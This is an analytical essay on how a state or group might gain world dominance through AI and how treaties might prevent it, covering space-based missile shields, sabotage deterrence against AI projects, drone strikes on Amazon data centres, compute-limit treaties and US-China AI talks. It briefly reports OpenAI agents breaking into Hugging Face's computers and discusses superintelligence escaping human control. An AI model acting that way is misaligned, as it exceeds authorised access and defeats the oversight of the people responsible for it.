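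Preventing other countries from reaching orbit looks much easier than stopping their nuclear missiles. In 2024 and 2025 the United States put more than five times as much mass into orbit as the rest of the world combined, and Forethought thinks it could probably deny launches to others within a few years. Rivals could jam or hack the interceptors, blind their sensors with lasers, fill low orbits with debris, or attack launch sites. Forethought expects the United States to be able to counter each of these, for example by keeping some weapons in higher orbits, but considers cyber attack the best reason to doubt that the blockade would be complete. A country denied access to space would keep its nuclear weapons but lose satellites that modern armies depend on.

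### Whether rivals would have time

Forethought estimates that building a full missile shield through ordinary wartime production might take four to eight years. The United States could perhaps launch the finished interceptors in two months and describe them as communications satellites, but it would struggle to hide the factories, tests and spending that came before. Rivals would have time to build more missiles, or weapons that avoid the shield, such as low-flying cruise missiles and drones.

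That would change if AI and robots could run factories that built more factories. A country ahead in both automation and launches might then make and deploy the shield before anyone could adapt. The military route therefore depends on much the same explosive growth as the economic one. Without that growth, Forethought expects a more expensive arms race in which deterrence survives.

The shield would be dangerous before it was finished. If a first strike destroyed nine-tenths of a rival's weapons, a shield that could stop only a tenth of the rival's full attack would be enough to stop the rest. As the constellation grew, the rival would have more reason to attack it, demand a halt to launches, or start a war while still able to retaliate. Forethought thinks a treaty is possible, because outsiders can see rockets launch even if they cannot easily tell what the rockets carry.

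The leader might also decline to use its advantage. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but did not. China's arsenal remained vulnerable to a first strike for more than three decades, and nobody attempted one. In a podcast that Forethought released in November 2026, its former researcher Avi Parrack said he expected the United States to build the ability to dominate space but not to use it fully. These cases make restraint plausible, but they involved leaders who expected a terrible war if they acted, and a leader who believed that his shield worked would have less reason to fear one.

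Even after complete success, the winner would still have other countries to govern, and it could not do that with missiles and shields. It might instead let other governments keep running their countries, using threats to make them give up their nuclear weapons and never rebuild them. If the threats always worked, this arrangement would come close to a single global authority.

### An alliance of democracies

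In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" that relied more on persuasion. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build up its own systems quickly, and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead, even if temporary, to achieve military superiority. At the same time, it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, much as President Eisenhower had offered peaceful nuclear technology in 1953.

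Amodei hoped that more and more countries would accept the offer, until the remaining adversaries found it better to stop competing than to fight a stronger coalition. Democracies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union broke up.

The physicist Max Tegmark responded that month in *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that nobody knew how to control AI far more capable than people, so a coalition that raced to build it would be more likely to lose control of it than to win. He wanted governments to set safety standards and companies to build AI tools for particular purposes instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University disputed another premise in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to build a superintelligence that would give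 it dominance. If he is right, a sprint by democracies could start such a race.

Tegmark's objection depends on how hard AI is to control, and Amodei also considered losing control of it a serious risk. He thought democracies would be safer with a lead because they could slow down without falling behind. That works only if they are willing to give up some of their lead for safety, which is harder when the lead is small.

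The coalition would also have to trust its strongest member, the United States. America's allies would depend on its promise to share computing power, which the Diffusion Rule gave them reason to doubt. A government could also stop being democratic after the coalition had given it military superiority, and Amodei's plan includes no body that could then restrain it.

If the strategy worked as he described, the result would probably resemble a hegemony more than a world government, because members would keep their own armies and laws. The world of 1991 is a useful comparison. The United States had no equal, and most countries wanted to trade with it. But Russia kept its nuclear weapons, and China later became a rival by using the trade and technology that the American-led order made available. To keep a lead like the one the United States had in 1991, the coalition would have to prevent rivals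 from catching up in that way, which Davidson found the most difficult part.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A country that expected to fall permanently under a rival's power might act first to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

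"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states have reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. If the builders keep control of the system, they may be able to dominate everyone else, and if they lose control, everyone is in danger. Other states could respond first with spying, then with covert sabotage of training runs, cyber attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally missiles. The paper argues that this threat would deter any state from making an open bid for dominance. It calls the situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and claims that it already exists. To make this deterrence more stable, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and let other states see enough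 to be sure that nobody is making such a bid.

This is a modern version of the balance-of-power theory, except that a state could act alone and would not have to defeat the leader's army. But it depends on other states noticing the bid in time. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its owner is training there. A decisive improvement might be an algorithm that only a few employees knew about and that ran on existing computers. Spies could help, and AI companies have not been good at keeping secrets, but a government planning for dominance would guard its project more closely.

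Timing an attack on the leader is just as difficult. In the growth example that reaches blow-up in 25 years, the leader is only three times as productive as its rival at the halfway point, and an attack would look like unprovoked aggression. When the lead reaches 11 to 1, only two and a half years remain, and the leader may already be able to defend itself. AI research has no event that signals when to attack as clearly as a nuclear missile launch signals when to retaliate, so a state could strike too early by mistake or wait too long.

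An attack might also only delay an AI project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that Iraq responded with a secret and more determined weapons programme. Sabotage could likewise drive an AI project into hidden or fortified sites.

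The amount of damage needed depends on the goal. To ruin one training run, a saboteur might need to corrupt its data or damage one site. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, so to remove that lead an attacker would have to destroy about 86 per cent of American capacity, which would mean attacking many buildings across a nuclear-armed country.

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the paper appeared. Mutual assured destruction discourages a first strike, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a state to be ready to strike first, on evidence it can never be sure of. If China fired missiles at a data centre in Tennessee, the United States would probably treat this as an attack on American soil and respond. China's leaders would know this, so the American government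 might doubt their threat to strike.

The threat can still deter despite the doubt, because an American president would have to consider that China might prefer a dangerous war to permanent subjection, particularly while its nuclear weapons still worked. Hidden sabotage carries less risk, since the victim may not know whether it suffered an attack or a fault. The argument shows more convincingly that an open bid for world domination would be dangerous than that someone would stop a quiet one.

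### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The war with Iran showed how easily drones can damage a data centre. On 1 March 2026, a day after American and Israeli bombing began, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the damage, some of which came from water used to put out fires. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these offer no protection against drones.

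Amazon divides each region into at least three zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. The drones disabled two of the three in the Emirates. Several large banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service reported disruption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article also cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, which called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon would not comment on this.

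The struck sites were still offline more than six months later, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had lost data permanently. But the disruption stayed local, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions.

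These attacks support the claim that a state much weaker than the United States can put data centres out of action for months. They provide little evidence about deterrence, because Iran was already under heavy bombardment and had less to fear from escalation than a country at peace would. It also hit commercial buildings in small neighbouring states, and nobody has shown that it was trying to stop an AI project. Companies that want to build large AI centres in the Gulf now have to plan for air defence, though centres in the American interior remain much harder to reach.

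### How large the American lead is

The usual estimate is that Chinese models are about six months behind American ones. Epoch AI obtained a similar figure in early 2026 by combining many tests into one scale and measuring how long Chinese developers took to match each new American high score. The delay since 2023 averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. This method covers only released models, so it could miss a large lead inside a laboratory. Tests also measure some abilities better than others.

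The value of a six-month lead in AI depends on how close the leader is to its blow-up, the point at which the growth equation gives infinite output. If China followed the same accelerating path as the United States six months later, the ratio of US to Chinese productivity would be 1 + 6/m, where m is the number of months until the US blow-up. The United States would be only 5 per cent more productive ten years before that point, but twice as productive six months before it and seven times as productive one month before it. A rival that copied faster than in the past, or attacked during those last months, would change the result.

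The United States is far ahead in computing power and satellite launches, while China is well ahead in manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, more than in all other countries combined. If future growth depends on machines that build machines, China could produce more than the United States even with slightly worse AI.

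### Estimates of the probability

Published probabilities that one person or group will rule the world are scarce, and most rest on personal judgement. The guesses by Bostrom, Caplan and Davidson do not make up for this shortage, because Bostrom set no date and included benign singletons, Caplan's 5 per cent covered a thousand years, and Davidson's 10 per cent was for a coup in one country within thirty years.

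For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about a related danger. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Some of these outcomes might involve a single ruling machine, but others would not, and the questions did not cover rule by a person or government. The difference between wordings also suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate.

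Multiplying guesses together adds little. Suppose Davidson's 10 per cent is correct, and the plotters have a one in five chance of gaining a large enough lead over other countries and then a one in five chance of overcoming nuclear deterrence. The chance of world rule by this route would be 0.4 per cent over thirty years. If the two invented chances were each one in two, it would be 2.5 per cent, about six times as high, and no existing evidence can settle which figure is closer to the truth.

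## Worldwide control of computing power by treaty

If governments feared some technology more than they feared each other, they could also create a worldwide authority by agreement, as the United States proposed for uranium in 1946. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known recent argument that they may one day have to.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have mostly been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Bostrom thought people had avoided a black one mainly through luck.

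His main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He supposes instead that anyone could make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and someone else would soon have made the same discovery. After a few cities had burned, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries and raided homes to find more.

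The argument has four steps:

1. If people keep inventing, some technology will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions.
2. Under present conditions, no state can reliably stop every small group on its territory from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
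3. Avoiding devastation therefore means either holding back the technology or changing one of these conditions.
4. Holding back all dangerous technology, or changing everyone's motives, is unlikely to work. A general defence therefore needs much stronger policing inside countries and much stronger governance among them.

Bostrom defined devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The Next Web (2019) called his four possible remedies "terrifying".

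Policing becomes an international matter because weak policing in one country is enough to allow a disaster. Suppose each of 193 states has a 99.9 per cent chance each year of stopping every such attack planned on its soil. The chance that all of them succeed is about 82 per cent, so an attack would get through roughly once every six years. Other black balls would involve governments rather than small groups. A weapon that gave a great advantage to whoever struck first could push two governments into a war that neither wanted, and watching their citizens would not prevent it.

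Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018) he also warned against relying too much on governance. His doubt is hard to settle because the hypothesis concerns inventions nobody has made. For the same reason, police don't know which invention to look for and have to watch everything. Bostrom imagined, as an extreme case, a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones.

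A government with that much surveillance could itself become a disaster, as Bryan Caplan feared. It might also anger some people enough that they would want the destruction it was meant to prevent. Bostrom accepted that his argument was only one consideration among several.

The hypothesis also does not require one authority over everything. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and none of them gave up its army. But they had to give up little under that treaty, and would have to give up much more under a treaty on a decisive weapon. Bostrom also suggested narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. This kind of control works only if the dangerous technology needs something scarce, and people who want to apply it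 to AI usually choose chips.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft treaty, with comments on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI much smarter than people at every mental task would probably escape human control if companies built it with present methods. They want a halt until researchers solve this problem, which might take decades, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify it.

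| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10^22 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Keeping chips together or linked | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored buildings |

The ban on large training runs would stop companies from building new models at the scale they use now. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, used about twenty times as much computing power as the limit would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

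Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, they would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years for 10^24. Someone who hid a cluster just below the chip limit could therefore avoid the approval rule quite easily, but would need years to train a banned model. The American rule of November 2026, by comparison, lets a data centre rent about 47 times as much computing power to Chinese companies without a licence.

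The approval rule would apply to far more than the large AI companies. One H100 chip could perform 10^22 operations in about 7,000 hours, which would cost $17,500 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Many university departments can afford a computation of that size, and they would need an international body's permission to run it.

Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would take 27 times as much computation today. They would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, and restrict larger training runs to techniques on an approved list. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such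 research, and would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

### Inspection, enforcement and the two vetoes

Police and intelligence agencies would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, informers and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Officials would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored buildings, so that they could tell whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant functions in the chips will later make some of these visits unnecessary. They reject voluntary registration because the American and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

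Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to "other means at their disposal", a phrase that leaves room for sabotage or force. Under the draft, everyone would presume that unapproved work above the limits was an attempt at superintelligence. This would remove the need to prove a developer's intent, as the ban on private uranium mines proposed in 1946 would have done.

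An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would appoint a director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, to run a technical body with divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research. The director-general could tighten or loosen some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

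These vetoes make the plan easier for both governments to accept, but they bring back the problem that worried Baruch. The Council approves inspections of suspicious sites. If approval requires consensus even when the site belongs to a member, the American government could block a search in Texas and the Chinese government could block one in Inner Mongolia. Each would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies, which the draft encourages.

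The Council could invite some other countries to its debates and might admit a few as members, but the first two members would decide. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement because it reflects who already holds power over AI. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months after an American halt, and that someone else would catch up perhaps two years after both countries halted. So they need every country to join, and they expect American and Chinese influence to bring in most of the reluctant ones. They accept that neither government is willing to sign now, and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

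### Lighter schemes

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an international agency like the IAEA for the most powerful AI projects. The agency could inspect systems above a certain level of ability or computing power, require audits and restrict their use. The next month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea but only member states could create the agency. An agency modelled closely on the IAEA would have to report violations to the Security Council, where both leading AI powers have a veto.

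In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body that would certify countries rather than inspect companies, much as international organisations check national aviation regulators. Members would refuse to sell AI hardware to countries that failed certification, or to buy products made with those countries' AI. Each country would police its own firms, so the organisation would need few inspectors and no power to enter a data centre. A country with its own chips and a large home market could still do without a certificate.

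The United States and China could also check each other without an agency. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia eighteen visits a year each to the other's nuclear bases, and the two governments handled disputes between themselves. This worked for about a decade, until the visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after its relations with the United States collapsed over Ukraine.

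*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes how similar visits might work for chips. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. Inspectors would compare the records from a random sample of chips with the owner's account of its training runs. If a company with 100,000 chips secretly used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 1,000. The check would fail if the company kept those 1,000 chips in a building that the inspectors didn't know about.

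The pacing proposals of 2026 asked for less than any of these treaties. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to host outside evaluators and coordinate on the speed of development, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company can do that alone, but agreeing on a speed requires rivals to trust one another and may require help from governments, because competition law restricts such agreements.

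Amodei and Altman warned again about the risks on 30 November. A few days later, Chinese specialists at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the calls to slow AI development, according to a Turkish news report, DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most. He wanted restrictions only on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He proposed safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

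The specialists did not dismiss the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said AI systems had begun helping to improve themselves, and the group favoured working with the United States on safety. Their objection is also understandable because China is behind, and a slowdown agreed today would preserve the American lead.

### How far chips resemble uranium

These schemes are usually modelled on nuclear inspection, and in some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. Few companies can make chips, a chip factory is very hard to hide, and five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. About 440 nuclear power reactors operate in some thirty countries, so inspecting the largest AI data centres would not obviously be a bigger job than the IAEA's.

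Smaller owners would be much harder to monitor. If those five companies hold 71 per cent of roughly 17 million H100-equivalents, everyone else holds about five million, enough for some 300,000 clusters at the draft treaty's limit of sixteen. One such cluster fits in two servers and draws about 20 kilowatts, while the Huawei data centre that Epoch AI studied by satellite can draw 170 megawatts. Satellites can therefore help enforce a limit on huge projects, but not the limit of sixteen that Scher and colleagues want.

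Nuclear work also leaves better evidence than computing does. An inspector can wipe a wall with a cloth and find particles of enriched uranium years after the equipment is gone. A chip that trained a banned model last month looks the same as one that did permitted work, unless it logged its activity.

Civilian use makes AI chips harder to control by treaty than nuclear material. Most power reactors run on uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, so inspectors can treat a stock of highly enriched uranium as suspicious. An AI chip needs no conversion, and its owner can switch it from answering customers' questions to training a new model within minutes. Hospitals, banks and armies would also have reasons to keep inspectors away from their machines.

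Nuclear inspectors can look for a fixed quantity of material because of the physics of a bomb. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed to make one. AI has no such fixed minimum. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability falls each year to a third of what it was, a limit of sixteen H100 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, and to less than one after three years, to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to check ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would also stop the research that reduces the computation needed.

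Hoarded chips lose their relative value much faster than hoarded plutonium, which helps an export ban. A treaty that held back everyone else would lose most of this advantage. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A hidden stock would remain dangerous until the chips wore out, and better algorithms would make it more dangerous.

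The analogy with uranium also fails if someone breaks the treaty once and publishes the trained model, because even inspectors who counted every chip would then be too late to stop the model from spreading.

### Who would control the controllers

Critics can argue that such a regime would create the power it was meant to prevent. An agency that knows the location of every large computer, approves training runs and tracks researchers would have more control over AI than any government has now, and whoever took over the agency would gain that control.

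Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This reply depends on someone being able to control the superintelligence, which they doubt present methods allow. Their position is consistent, since they want to prevent both control by a few people and a superintelligence that nobody controls. But someone who thinks superintelligence is far away has little reason to accept the agency's powers today.

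A more general defence is that verification can be designed so that inspectors check how chips are used without reading customers' files, several countries share the decisions, and rules can expire. Scher and colleagues mention narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards, and Sastry and colleagues earlier suggested requiring several parties to approve each large training run.

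How shared control works depends on whether the chips need permission to run. Suppose every AI chip needs new permission each month, and five states each hold a key.

| Keys needed to renew permission | States that could together approve a forbidden run | States that could together shut the chips down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose five states each hold a key for approving the use of computing power. If one key is enough, any state can approve its own cheating, but if all five are required, any state can shut down computers everywhere by withholding its key. Requiring three keys is a compromise, though an alliance of three states could still do either. With only two states, no compromise is possible. If one key is enough, either state can cheat, and if both are required, either can shut down the other's data centres and everyone else's.

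Chips could instead run normally unless several states together ordered them to stop. This would prevent a single hostile government from shutting down the chips that hospitals and banks rely on. But a state that broke the agreement could disconnect its chips so that the order never arrived, and the other states would then have to send inspectors or use force. The draft agreement starts with inspectors inside the buildings that house the chips, which gives outsiders much less power to shut them down than a remote switch would.

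The United States and China, which would run the agreement, could leave it much more easily than other countries could. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea used that right. Whatever an AI treaty said about withdrawal, nobody could force the United States or China to stay without risking a nuclear war. Each could take back the computers on its soil and begin training again. A country such as Brazil or Nigeria would lose its supply of chips if it left, and might face sanctions or worse.

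The restrictions would also be easier to keep than to end. If lifting a limit took consensus, either government could keep the ban in force after the danger had passed, perhaps to keep a say over its rivals' industries. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for ending the halt, such as years of success in making AI safe, but people would still have to judge whether the world had met them.

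An agency captured by one country could do a lot of harm without an army. It could pass on trade secrets, approve an ally's projects, delay a rival's and send inspectors wherever that country wanted to look. In a similar case, American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. But a captured agency could not make American or Chinese troops obey it, and either government could expel the inspectors if it found out.

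Two governments acting together would be harder to resist than one. If the United States and China agreed to use the regime against everyone else, no other country could easily obtain advanced chips, and there would be nobody on the Council to object. The vetoes wouldn't protect third countries, because they only protect the United States and China from each other.

They also do not protect citizens from their own governments. Each state would gain new legal powers to find computers, question researchers and punish forbidden work, and its foreign partner might not object if it used those powers against political opponents. The narrow version of the reply is therefore most convincing for a few hundred large data centres. It is much weaker for a limit of sixteen chips and a ban on research, because police would have to watch many more people to enforce them.

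### The talks between Washington and Beijing

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quoted China's Commerce Ministry calling the conversation the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade talks.

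When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans prefer the term "super intelligence". Both provide for conversation and warnings, but not for limits on training or inspections of each other's data centres.

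Even the warning channel needs a lot of work. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. One likely case is an AI system breaking into computers in the other country, much as OpenAI's agents broke into those of the American company Hugging Face in July. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He said China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

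Bessent wanted to go somewhat further. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Specialists in each country would then at least learn how the other recognises a dangerous system, knowledge that any later treaty would require.

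President Trump has been less willing to accept outside rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His understanding with Xi about keeping people involved in military decisions does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough.

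The governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round. Military officials also met in Washington at the start of November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported in early December that progress on a memorandum to prevent military accidents had been slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

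Trump and Xi were then days away from their fourth meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, had said they would meet at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.
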